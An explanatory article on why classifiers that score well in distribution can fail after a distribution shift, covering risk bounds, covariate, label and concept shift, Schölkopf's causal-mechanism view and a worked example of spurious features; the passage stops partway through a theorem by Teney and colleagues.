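# Out-of-distribution generalisation versus in-distribution accuracy: why models that fit one dataset well can fail on another

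## What do in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy measure?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "bird" or "no bird" to photographs, after fitting its parameters to labelled examples. Its in-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of labels it gets right on new examples from the same source as its training data. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share it gets right on examples of the same task from a different source, such as another country's photographs or another hospital's patients. Researchers call the change of source a distribution shift. A model that scores 95% in distribution may score 80% or 50% after a shift. Researchers disagree about whether raising ID accuracy tends to raise OOD accuracy too or can lower it, partly because they treat different claims about the two measures as the same.

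### Risk and the held-out test set

Statisticians represent a source of data as a probability distribution $P$ over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its label. They usually assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every pair comes from the same $P$ and no pair influences which one comes next. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) gives an example where independence fails. A trader who acts on a model's forecasts picks the next stock partly based on earlier gains and losses, so the model's inputs depend on its own past outputs. Images from a fixed camera in a forest come much closer to satisfying the assumption, though a sighting of a rare bird could violate it by attracting poachers who affect what the camera records next.

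Let $\ell(y, f(x))$ be a loss that equals 0 when model $f$ gives the correct label and 1 when it does not. The risk of $f$ under $P$ is its average loss over everything that $P$ could produce:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(y, f(x))]$$

With this loss, ID accuracy is simply $1 - R_P(f)$. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody knows $P$. Ordinary training therefore works with a substitute, the average loss on the $m$ training examples:

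$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Choosing the $f$ that makes this average smallest is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). (In practice the training loss is usually a smoother function than the count of errors, but the idea is the same.)

A low training loss proves little if the family of candidate functions is too rich. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, use the example of predicting telephone numbers from people's names: a model with enough capacity can store every pair in the directory, and it will be useless on the next name. They measure capacity by the VC dimension $h$, the largest number of points that functions from the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, $h$ is 3. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the family satisfies

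$$R_P(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(h\left(\log\frac{2m}{h}+1\right)+\log\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

For straight lines and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.06 with 10,000 training examples and less than 0.01 with a million. So with enough data relative to capacity, a model that fits its training set will also do well on new examples from $P$, though the proof requires i.i.d. data.

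For large neural networks, practitioners rely less on such bounds than on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples from $P$ that they don't use in training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for it to work: the test examples must be independent of the model, they must be i.i.d. draws from the distribution of interest, and there must be enough of them. The number needed is manageable. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way.

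*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that the makers of a benchmark can ensure the i.i.d. condition holds by how they construct the task. If they shuffle one collection of images and split it in two, both halves come from the same distribution. This does not ensure that a user's images will come from that distribution too.

### From one distribution to another

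Let $Q$ be the distribution on which somebody actually uses the model. The risk there is

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(y, f(x))]$$

and OOD accuracy is $1 - R_Q(f)$. Only the subscript has changed, but a test set from $P$ is an estimate of $R_P$ and carries no information about $R_Q$ unless something connects the two distributions. Cho proves the point with a deliberately nasty $Q$. Take a task with two labels, keep the inputs of $P$ as they are, and reverse the labels, so that $Q(y \mid x) = 1 - P(y \mid x)$. A classifier with 95% accuracy under $P$ now has exactly 5% under $Q$, and each further point gained under $P$ is a point lost under $Q$. The only way to avoid the loss is not to learn at all.

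The reversal example shows that inferring accuracy on $Q$ from accuracy on $P$ requires a premise about how the two distributions differ. It is fair to object that nobody would regard the reversed problem as the same task. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distribution shift in language tasks, uses the same reversal to argue that "any $Q$ different from $P$" is too broad a definition to be useful.

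Here is one such premise. Suppose that no pair $(x,y)$ is more than $w$ times as probable under $Q$ as under $P$. Then

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell(y,f(x))\right] \le w\,R_P(f)$$

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) contains a bound of this form for models that learn a new task from examples in their input, but it covers shifts between tasks rather than data points. If $w$ is 3, a model with 5% error in distribution has at most 15% error out of distribution. If $w$ is 20, the bound allows 100% error, so it is useless. In the reversed-label case with noise-free labels, $w$ is infinite. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for all of the model's errors to fall on the examples that $Q$ makes more common.

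Other theory uses an additive penalty instead of a multiplicative one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) continues a two-decade-old line of work that bounds the error on $Q$ by the error on $P$ plus some measure of the distance between $P$ and $Q$. The bound's usefulness depends on the measure, and the most common measures generally give vacuous guarantees, according to *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*.

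### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, and the standard classification sorts shifts by which factor changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines covariate, label and concept shift this way. Definitions of subpopulation shift treat the data as a mixture of groups.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
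|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, $P(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | A translation system trained on news articles meets social media comments |
| Label shift | the label frequencies, $P(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | A COVID-19 diagnosis model from the winter of 2021 is still in use in 2024, when far fewer patients have the disease |
| Concept shift | the input-label relation, $P(y \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | A word that one community treats as a slur is a friendly term in another |
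| Subpopulation shift | the proportions of the groups | the distribution within each group | A text collection that was mostly American English becomes mostly British |

Under label shift, a change in $P(y)$ also changes $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose that half of the patients in the COVID-19 example are infected, and that 80% of infected patients cough, compared with 10% of the others. Then 89% of coughing patients are infected. If infections fall to 20% of patients and the coughing rates stay the same, that share drops to 67%. A model that learned the old share will overestimate the risk for everyone who coughs. However, a simple rule that labels patients as infected if they cough and uninfected otherwise becomes more accurate, rising from 85% to 88%, so a shift doesn't necessarily lower accuracy.

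The same figures show why unlabelled data from the new distribution may not be enough to determine a model's accuracy there. The clinic observes only that the share of patients with a cough has fallen from 45% to 24%. If the cause is label shift, the rule's accuracy is now 88%. If it is covariate shift, where 89% of those who cough are still infected, accuracy is 83.5%. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that, without assumptions about the nature of the shift, no method of estimating accuracy on the new distribution works in every case, even when $P$ and the new inputs are completely known. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind for any learning system, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

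### Environments and features

Real shifts are often easier to describe by where the data came from. An environment is a set of circumstances, such as a hospital, a country or a year, with its own data distribution. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment considered. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training distribution but predicts it differently, or not at all, in another distribution.

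Cho illustrates the difference with bird photographs from a forest. Birds are easiest to photograph when they sit, so their pictures tend to have a branch near the bottom. A detector could rely on either the bird or the branch and work well in the forest. Indoors, where the birds are in cages, a detector that relies on the branch fails. Cho equates the correlation that holds in both settings with the causal one, in line with Schölkopf's causal account of shifts.

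Something similar happens in natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* reports that crowd workers who had to invent contradictions often used words like "not" and "never". Negation therefore predicted the label "contradiction", and models trained by ERM fail on test sentences where this pattern does not hold.

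Spurious features can carry real information. In the forest photographs, the branch is informative, and when leaves hide most of the bird, a detector that uses the branch will guess better than one that does not. A feature is spurious only relative to a set of environments, so someone who will only ever photograph birds in that forest has no reason to want a detector that ignores the branch.

### Three meanings of overfitting

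In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues noted in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* that "overfitting" had become an umbrella term for any unwanted drop in performance. People use it for at least three different kinds of failure on new data.

In the textbook kind of overfitting, the model learns accidental features of its training sample, as with the memorised telephone directory, so $\hat R(f)$ is low while $R_P(f)$ is high. The error will show up on any fresh test set from $P$.

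Adaptive overfitting comes from reusing a test set. If researchers try hundreds of models on the same test examples and keep the best one, part of its score may be specific to those examples, even though it never trained on them. This violates Freiesleben and Zezulka's first condition, that the test data be independent of the model. The published score is then too high, which a fresh test set from $P$ would again reveal.

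A model overfits to the distribution when it relies on regularities that are real in $P$ but absent or reversed in $Q$, as with the branch. Fresh data from $P$, however much there is, will not reveal the problem, because the regularities hold there too. Of the three, only this one can coexist with excellent accuracy on a fresh ID test set. Whether it should be called "overfitting" is debatable, since ERM has worked as intended by the standard of $P$.

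Recht and colleagues provide a formula that keeps test-set reuse and distribution shift apart. Let $L_S$ be a model's loss on an old test set $S$ from $P$, and $L_{S'}$ its loss on a new test set $S'$ from $Q$. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - R_P) + (R_P - R_Q) + (R_Q - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which widens when the test set is reused. The second is the distribution gap. The last is sampling error in the new test set, which is negligible if $S'$ is large enough. For a single model, the sum alone is not enough to determine how much of a drop comes from the adaptivity gap and how much from the distribution gap.

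### Gap, inverse correlation and trade-off

Suppose that nobody has misused the test sets and a model still does worse on $Q$ than on $P$. The difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy is its accuracy gap. We can't choose between models from this gap alone, because it is compatible with almost any relation between models.

If one model has 95% ID and 80% OOD accuracy and another has 90% and 75%, both lose 15 points under the shift, but the first is more accurate both in and out of distribution. Recht and colleagues report a similar real pair. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, PNASNet scored 82.9% on the original test images and 72.2% on newly collected ones, while the older ResNet-152 scored 78.3% and 67.0%. Both networks lost about 11 points, and PNASNet was more accurate on both sets.

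If the first model instead scores 95% in distribution and 70% out of distribution, while the rival stays at 90% and 75%, choosing the first model means gaining five points in distribution and losing five out of distribution. This trade-off does not depend on how much accuracy either model loses after the shift, or whether it loses any. A model that scores 90% and 92% and another that scores 88% and 94% both do better after the shift, but choosing between them still means giving up some accuracy either in or out of distribution.

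A gap can also come from the data rather than the model. If the photographs from $Q$ are so blurred that no classifier could label more than 82% of them correctly, a model with 80% accuracy on them can improve by at most two percentage points.

ID and OOD accuracy are inversely correlated when, across a set of models, those with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes the patterns that can appear on a scatter plot of OOD against ID accuracy, with one dot per model. A rising line means that the two accuracies improve together, and a falling line is the inverse correlation. A vertical line means that models with nearly the same ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy. This is a sign of underspecification, in which the training task does not determine which of many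 equally good solutions a model learns. A flat line near the bottom means that no model performs well under the distribution shift.

A correlation between ID and OOD accuracy summarises all the models in a set, whereas a trade-off concerns only the best ones. In a finite set, a negative correlation and a trade-off can therefore each occur without the other, although Teney and colleagues read the first as implying the second. Suppose four models have ID/OOD accuracies of 70/55%, 80/65%, 90/75% and 95/70%. The correlation is about 0.9, but choosing between the last two models, the only ones anybody would consider using, means trading ID accuracy against OOD accuracy. If five models instead have accuracies of 95/80%, 94/60%, 92/65%, 88/72% and 85/78%, the correlation is about −0.3, but there is no trade-off because the first model is best on both measures.

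A trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy depends on which models people have trained. Suppose one model scores 95% in-distribution and 70% out-of-distribution, and another scores 90% and 75%. A third model that scores 95% and 80% would remove the trade-off, unless the two distributions differ in a way that makes such a model impossible.

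## What does Schölkopf argue about models trained on one distribution?

Whether there is a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy depends on how the two distributions differ. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Bernhard Schölkopf argues that real distributions come from causal mechanisms and that a shift changes some of those mechanisms. A model that has learned only statistical dependences may be relying on dependences that change with them. Schölkopf does not claim that higher in-distribution accuracy lowers out-of-distribution accuracy, and that claim follows from his premises only if others are added.

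### The i.i.d. assumption behind the successes

Schölkopf lists four ingredients in machine learning's successes: large datasets, models with many adjustable parameters, fast computers, and problems that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). He thinks people often ignore the last one. Some problems are i.i.d. from the start, such as recognising images from a benchmark. Engineers make others i.i.d., for example by carefully collecting a training set that matches the application. Another example is DeepMind's "experience replay", in which an agent that learns by trial and error stores its observations and later trains on them in shuffled order.

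For i.i.d. data, some algorithms provably approach the lowest risk that any model could achieve under $P$ as the amount of data grows. Even a simple vote among the most similar training examples does so, if the number of examples that vote grows at a suitable rate with the data. Schölkopf therefore finds it unsurprising that machines can match or surpass people on such problems. But these results concern generalisation from one data point to the next. He considers generalisation from one problem to the next much harder, and says that most current practice and most theoretical results do not address it.

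Schölkopf's best-known example is a cow on a beach. A vision system that normally recognises cows with high accuracy may miss this one because its training photographs rarely showed cows on beaches. He also retells the story of a neural network that learned to classify tanks. Its makers found that it had relied on something like the weather or the time of day, which indicated the type of tank only because of how the pictures were collected. Schölkopf calls the tank story an urban legend and gives no measurements for the cow, so the examples explain how a model could fail under a shift but not how often this happens.

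In another example, Alice is looking for a laptop rucksack online, and the web shop suggests a laptop to go with it. She probably wants the rucksack because she already has a laptop. The shop's statistics may still be sound, since people who own such rucksacks tend to own laptops. But mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which purchase causes the other. The direction matters when the shop recommends something, because a recommendation is an intervention, which changes the system that produced the data.

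For example, suppose half of all customers own a laptop, 40% of those laptop owners also own a laptop rucksack, and nobody else owns a rucksack. In the shop's data, every rucksack owner has a laptop. If the shop gives everybody a rucksack, only half of rucksack owners will have a laptop. If it instead gives everybody a laptop, and nothing else links the two purchases, 40% of laptop owners will have a rucksack, as before.

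### Causal mechanisms

Schölkopf represents the direction of causation with a structural causal model. Every variable $X_i$ gets its value from an assignment

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ (the "parents" of $X_i$) are the variables that directly cause it, $f_i$ is a deterministic function, and $U_i$ is noise that stands for everything unexplained. Arrows from causes to effects form a graph without loops. The noise terms must be independent of each other, since a dependence between two of them would mean that the model lacks some common cause. An intervention replaces one assignment, for instance with a constant, and leaves the rest alone. Giving everybody a rucksack does this to the assignment for rucksacks, which is why owning a laptop no longer makes a difference to it.

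With independent noise, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

$$p(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

In the causal factorisation, each factor describes one mechanism. The same distribution has many other factorisations. All of them, including the causal one, describe a single dataset equally well, and the differences between them matter only when the distribution changes.

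Schölkopf uses the example of weather stations, where altitude $A$ affects temperature $T$, so the causal factorisation is $p(A)\,p(T \mid A)$. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, but the physics linking altitude to temperature is much the same in both. Suppose 20% of Austrian stations and 50% of Swiss ones are at high altitude, and in both countries 90% of high stations and 20% of low ones are cold (these figures are invented too). In the causal factorisation, only the share of high stations changes between countries. In the reverse factorisation, $p(T)\,p(A \mid T)$, both factors change. The share of cold stations rises from 34% in Austria to 55% in Switzerland, and the share of cold stations that are high rises from 53% to 82%. A model that predicts temperature from altitude can therefore be used in Switzerland without changes after being trained in Austria, but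 one that predicts altitude from temperature needs new data.

Schölkopf generalises this into the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process generating a system's variables consists of autonomous modules. Changing one mechanism $p(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$ does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another. The variables can still depend strongly on each other, as altitude and temperature do. He adds the hypothesis that small shifts usually affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call the Sparse Mechanism Shift principle. It is a conjecture about the world and does not define how small a shift must be or how few factors it may affect.

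Observational data may not reveal the mechanisms that produced them. For example, the number of storks correlates with the birth rate across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and observational data on the two variables cannot show which is true without further assumptions. A held-out test set from $P$ is also observational data, so good results on it do not show that a model relies on stable mechanisms. Measuring more variables helps because a causal graph can imply patterns of independence among them. Data from several environments also help because a researcher can look for relations that hold in all of them, but shuffling the data to make them i.i.d. discards the information needed to do this.

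### Predicting effects and predicting causes

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf and colleagues had earlier worked out how the direction of causation affects prediction. In causal learning, the inputs cause the label, as when a model predicts temperature from altitude. In anticausal learning, the label causes the inputs, as when a clinic infers an infection from a cough. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf consider anticausal tasks ubiquitous in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018). Their examples include recognising objects from images or sounds and inferring people's characteristics from their behaviour.

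In causal learning, $p(y \mid x)$ is itself a mechanism, so the principle implies that it survives a change in $p(x)$. Robustness to covariate shift is therefore to be expected. In anticausal learning, the mechanism is $p(x \mid y)$, and what the model learns is a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

A change in $p(y)$ alone is enough to alter it, as it did in the COVID-19 example when infections fell.

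Knowing the causal direction can also help repair the model. Suppose the clinic in that example assumes that infection causes coughing and that the mechanism has stayed the same, so that 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others still cough. Since 24% of all patients now cough, the new infection rate $\pi$ satisfies $0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.24$. So $\pi$ is 20%, and the clinic can correct its predictions without new labels.

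The principle also has an implication for semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set. Unlabelled inputs carry information only about $p(x)$. In causal learning, $p(x)$ should reveal nothing about $p(y \mid x)$, so these inputs shouldn't help, while in anticausal learning they can. Schölkopf reports that a meta-analysis of published benchmark results corroborated this. This gives the principle some empirical support, though the 2012 paper drew on only three earlier studies and included no new experiments. The evidence also concerns learning within one distribution, so it supports the claim about OOD robustness only indirectly.

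Kilbertus and colleagues ask when a model can generalise to inputs unlike any that $P$ produces, which they call strong generalisation. They expect it in causal learning if the laws of nature are continuous and if training identifies the mechanism instead of imitating it on the training inputs. They admit that the second condition is an "intuitive belief". They see no such justification in anticausal learning, because the inverse of a simple function can be very complicated. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but no one knows a fast way to recover them from their product.

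Anticausal models nevertheless do well in distribution, and Kilbertus and colleagues give several reasons. Some inverses are simple. Many tasks require only a coarse property of the cause, such as which digit somebody meant to write, not the state of the writer's brain. Most importantly, with enough data from $P$, a model can approximate even a complicated inverse on the inputs that $P$ produces. A model can therefore have high ID accuracy even if the function it learned fails on other inputs.

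They propose using the learned model to generate possible causes and a causal model to check each one. To classify a picture of a cat, a program could render three-dimensional objects from every angle until one rendering reproduced the picture. They prove that such a search finds a valid cause whenever one exists, provided that the set of possible causes is finite and a deterministic causal model is already available. The guarantee depends mostly on these conditions. They acknowledge that learning the causal model may itself be hard.

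### Risk over a set of interventions

Some distribution shifts happen because people respond to the model. A lender could score applicants by their current debt and their address. An applicant who wants a better score can pay off debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay a new loan, or move to a more affluent neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. Schölkopf suggests that a score based only on causal features would be more robust to this behaviour.

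In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues turned the idea into a training objective. They describe environments as interventions on a causal model with graph $G$. Let $\mathcal{P}_G$ be the set of distributions that the permitted interventions can produce. The worst-case OOD risk of a model is then

$$R_{\mathcal{P}_G}(f) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}_G} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(y, f(x))]$$

and the aim is to find the $f$ for which this maximum is smallest. In practice the maximum runs over the environments for which somebody has data. To assume that all data come from interventions on one causal model is weaker than to assume that they are i.i.d., but it's still a demanding assumption. Someone has to specify the graph and the interventions, and if the observed environments leave out some of the possible ones, the extra error can be arbitrarily large.

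Of the ideas in these papers, this objective comes closest to a trade-off between ID accuracy and robustness. Suppose that $\mathcal{P}_G$ contains only $P$ and one other distribution. One model has 5% error under $P$ and 30% under the other, and a second has 10% and 12%. ERM on data from $P$ selects the first model, while the worst-case criterion selects the second and gives up five points of ID accuracy. If there is a third model with 4% and 11%, both criteria select it, and no ID accuracy is lost. In general, the model with the lowest worst-case risk can never have lower risk under $P$ than the best ID model, but the two may be equal, so minimising worst-case risk doesn't always reduce ID accuracy.

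Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" once a problem violates the i.i.d. assumption. They would like a version of the VC bound with an extra term for the distance between training and test distributions, and they note that any such result needs assumptions, which could be causal or concern invariance. The independence of mechanisms would not be enough by itself, because it implies that changing one mechanism leaves the others intact, but a shift can still change the mechanism that a model has to predict. If altitude began to affect temperature differently, a model of the old effect would fail even though it had captured the true cause.

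### Does Schölkopf claim a trade-off?

Schölkopf compares four kinds of model in a table, including mechanistic models, which are typically differential equations, and causal graphical models. A causal graphical model has a graph and a distribution but lacks the functions $f_i$ needed to answer counterfactual questions (what would have happened if something had been different).

| What the model offers | Statistical | Causal graphical | Structural causal | Mechanistic |
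|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions for i.i.d. data | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Predictions after a shift or an intervention | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Answers to counterfactual questions | no | no | yes | yes |
| Insight into the physics | no | ? | ? | yes |
| Can be learned from data | yes | ? | ? | ? |

All four kinds of model get a "yes" for i.i.d. prediction. This doesn't mean that they are equally accurate, but nothing in the table suggests that causal models' robustness comes with lower ID accuracy. Schölkopf does indicate a disadvantage in the last row, where only statistical models get a clear "yes".

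Schölkopf writes that "statistical learning is fine" for someone who only wants predictions in an i.i.d. setting. He and von Kügelgen make the same point with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait of an organism. One gene causes the trait, while the other only shares a cause with the trait. Only switching off the causal gene would change the trait, but both genes are useful for predicting it as long as nobody intervenes.

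The only trade-off that Schölkopf's essay describes is the one the VC bound expresses, between capacity and training error within a single distribution. In the essay's example, Alice wants to send Bob the labels of a dataset whose inputs they both know. She can tell him which function to use from a set they have agreed on, then list the inputs that the function gets wrong. Naming a function from a larger set takes a longer message, but a smaller set leaves more errors to list.

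Schölkopf claims that success on i.i.d. problems leaves generalisation across problems unsolved. He does not claim that further gains in ID accuracy reduce OOD accuracy. His claim could be true whether ID and OOD accuracy rise together, are unrelated, or trade off against each other.

### From his premises to a trade-off

Divide a model's input into stable features $s$, for which $P(y \mid s) = Q(y \mid s)$, and the remaining features $u$. For the lender, let's say that debt is stable and address is not. The best ID rule, $f_P$, picks the label with the highest $P(y \mid s, u)$, and the best stable rule, $f_s$, picks the label with the highest $P(y \mid s)$. Since $f_P$ can always ignore $u$ when it is uninformative,

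$$R_P(f_P) \le R_P(f_s)$$

So the best ID rule uses every dependence that improves its guesses under $P$, whether or not the dependence reflects a stable mechanism. Dependences that don't reflect one, such as the one involving the address, may be different under $Q$, so the best ID rule need not be the best OOD rule. Schölkopf's premises don't establish an actual trade-off between the two, which would require further assumptions.

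For $f_s$ to be more accurate than $f_P$ under $Q$, the unstable dependence must change enough. If a few applicants move house to improve their scores, an affluent address becomes a weaker sign of repayment but may still be a useful one. In that case, $f_P$ remains more accurate than $f_s$ both in and out of distribution. With two labels, exactly one of the rules is right whenever they disagree, so $f_s$ is more accurate under $Q$ only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements under $Q$.

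The other features must also add information about the outcome that the stable features lack. If debt alone determined who repays, the address would never change the best guess, and $f_P$ would be the same rule as $f_s$. Similarly, when a cow is clearly visible in an image, the pasture behind it does little to improve a model's prediction.

Even then, a single model might do well on both distributions if it can tell them apart. It could use the background in photographs of pastures and ignore it whenever there is sand. A trade-off is unavoidable only if some inputs occur in both distributions and have different best answers in each. But training on pastures alone doesn't teach a model to treat sand differently, so there may well be a trade-off among the models that people actually train, even when another model could avoid it.

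Whether *further* gains in ID accuracy are harmful depends on where they come from. If a lender's model makes better use of debt, it becomes more accurate under both $P$ and $Q$. Only gains from using the address can make it less accurate after the shift.

These conditions have to be tested empirically, because the causal argument can't establish whether they hold. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) reports no trade-off among more than 31,000 models, although it says that trade-offs may exist. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that models using all available features were more accurate, both in and out of distribution, than models restricted to causal ones. In those datasets, features that don't causally influence the label evidently remained useful after the shift.

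## How can a gain in in-distribution accuracy cause a loss elsewhere?

A regression problem with just two features, one invariant and one spurious, shows how a gain in ID accuracy can lower OOD accuracy and how large the shift must be for this to happen.

### A worked example

Suppose we want to predict $y = x_{\text{inv}} + e$ from an invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ and a spurious feature $x_{\text{spu}} = y + n$. The variables $x_{\text{inv}}$, $e$ and $n$ are independent and have mean zero. Both $x_{\text{inv}}$ and $e$ have variance 1, while $n$ has variance $s$, which is 1 in training but may differ elsewhere. For example, $y$ could be the severity of a poisoning, $x_{\text{inv}}$ the dose, and $x_{\text{spu}}$ a blood test that some hospitals carry out more precisely than others.

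Consider predictors that average the two features, with weight $w$ on the spurious one:

$$f_w = (1-w)\,x_{\text{inv}} + w\,x_{\text{spu}}$$

Substituting the definitions gives $y - f_w = (1-w)e - wn$, so the mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - f_w)^2] = (1-w)^2 + w^2 s$$

The first term comes from the part of $y$ that the dose cannot predict, and it shrinks as the blood test gets more weight. The second is the noise that the blood test brings with it. (Making the weights add up to 1 rules out nothing useful. With arbitrary weights $a$ on the dose and $b$ on the test, the error is $(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + b^2 s$, which for any $b$ is lowest when $a = 1-b$.)

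The error is smallest at $w = 1/(1+s)$. With $s = 1$ and plenty of data, ERM therefore picks $w = 0.5$ and reaches an ID error of 0.5, half the error of a predictor that uses only the dose. Suppose that $s = 9$ out of distribution, so the test's typical error is three times as large. The table also gives accuracies for a classification version of the problem, in which all the variables are normally distributed and the model predicts only whether $y$ is positive.

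| Weight $w$ on $x_{\text{spu}}$ | ID error | OOD error | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 78.0% | 76.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.30 | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 83.3% | 69.2% |

Up to $w = 0.1$, both errors fall, because even the imprecise test adds some information. Beyond that point, lowering the ID error further raises the OOD error, and the trade-off gets much worse as $w$ increases. Going from $w = 0.1$ to $w = 0.2$ lowers the ID error by 0.14 and raises the OOD error by 0.10, but going from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the ID error by only 0.08 and raises the OOD error by 1.20. This is because the ID error hardly changes with $w$ near its minimum, while the OOD error climbs steeply there.

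Gains from the invariant feature don't increase OOD error. A model that ignores both features and always predicts zero has an error of 2 on either distribution. As the weight on the dose rises from 0 to 1, with no weight on the test, both errors fall from 2 to 1. A plot of the whole series of models would show ID and OOD performance improving together over most of the range, then diverging as ID performance nears its maximum.

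### How large does the shift have to be?

The ERM solution has an OOD error of $0.25 + 0.25s$, and a predictor that ignores the spurious feature (the blood test) has an error of 1. So ERM does worse out of distribution only if $s$ exceeds 3. In the classification version, the two predictors have equal accuracy at $s = 4$, so the threshold depends on the measure of performance.

If $s$ is at most 1, the test is at least as precise as in training. The best OOD weight, $1/(1+s)$, is then at least 0.5, so raising $w$ from 0 to 0.5 steadily reduces both the ID and OOD errors. When $s$ is between 1 and 3, the last part of the ID gain increases the OOD error, but the ERM solution still has a lower OOD error than ignoring the test. With $s = 2$, the OOD error falls from 1.00 at $w = 0$ to 0.67 at $w = 1/3$, then rises to 0.75 at $w = 0.5$.

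The turning point comes earlier when the shift is larger. Using the blood test lowers the ID error by 0.5. With $s = 2$, the OOD error also falls during the first 89% of that reduction, but with $s = 9$ it falls only during the first 36%, and with $s = 99$ only during the first 4%. Teney and colleagues likewise order the scatter-plot patterns they expect by the size of the shift, though they describe this ordering as rather informal. They expect ID and OOD performance to rise together under the mildest shifts and inverse correlations to become more likely under larger ones. Under extreme shifts, they expect hardly anything a model learned to remain useful.

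The direction of a shift matters as well as its size, because a feature's relationship to the target can reverse. Teney and colleagues describe two object classes that appear against two backgrounds in the training images, with the backgrounds swapped out of distribution. In the regression example, a comparable reversal would be $x_{\text{spu}} = -y + n$. If the variance of $n$ stays at 1, the OOD error becomes $1 + 2w + 6w^2$. This rises as soon as the model puts any weight on the test, reaching 3.5 at $w = 0.5$, so there is no initial range of $w$ over which both errors improve.

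More training data would not help in any of these cases, because a larger sample only brings ERM closer to the weight of 0.5. Teney and colleagues make the same point about image collections where a class appears more often with one background than with others.

Choosing a better weight requires some knowledge about $s$. If we know only that $s$ will not exceed 9, $w = 0.1$ minimises the worst possible error, which is an instance of the worst-case criterion that Schölkopf and colleagues proposed. If $s$ has no upper limit, only $w = 0$ keeps the error bounded. Both choices reduce ID performance, with no benefit if $s$ turns out to be 1 after all.

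### Teney and colleagues' theorem

Teney and colleagues prove a more general result with the same kind of model. They allow any number of features and write, for each environment $E$ (either ID or OOD),

$$y = \gamma^\top x_{\text{inv}} + \epsilon_{\text{inv}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu},i} = y + \alpha^{E}_i\,\epsilon_{\text{spu},i}$$

The coefficients $\gamma$ are the same in both environments. The number $\alpha^{E}_i$ sets how noisy the $i$-th spurious feature is, and it can change between environments. The worked example has one feature of each kind, with $\alpha$ equal to 1 in distribution and 3 out of distribution.

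Suppose that a linear model uses some set of $d$ features $x_d$. Let $\beta_d$ be the coefficients that minimise its squared error on ID data, and apply these same coefficients everywhere:

$$L_{\text{ID}}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[(y - x_d^\top \beta_d)^2], \qquad L_{\text{OOD}}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[(y - x_d^\top \beta_d)^2]$$

Now add one more spurious feature and fit the coefficients again, still on ID data. The theorem states that if the new feature's noise level differs enough between the environments, then

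$$L_{\text{ID}}(d+1) < L_{\text{ID}}(d) \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{OOD}}(d+1) > L_{\text{OOD}}(d)$$

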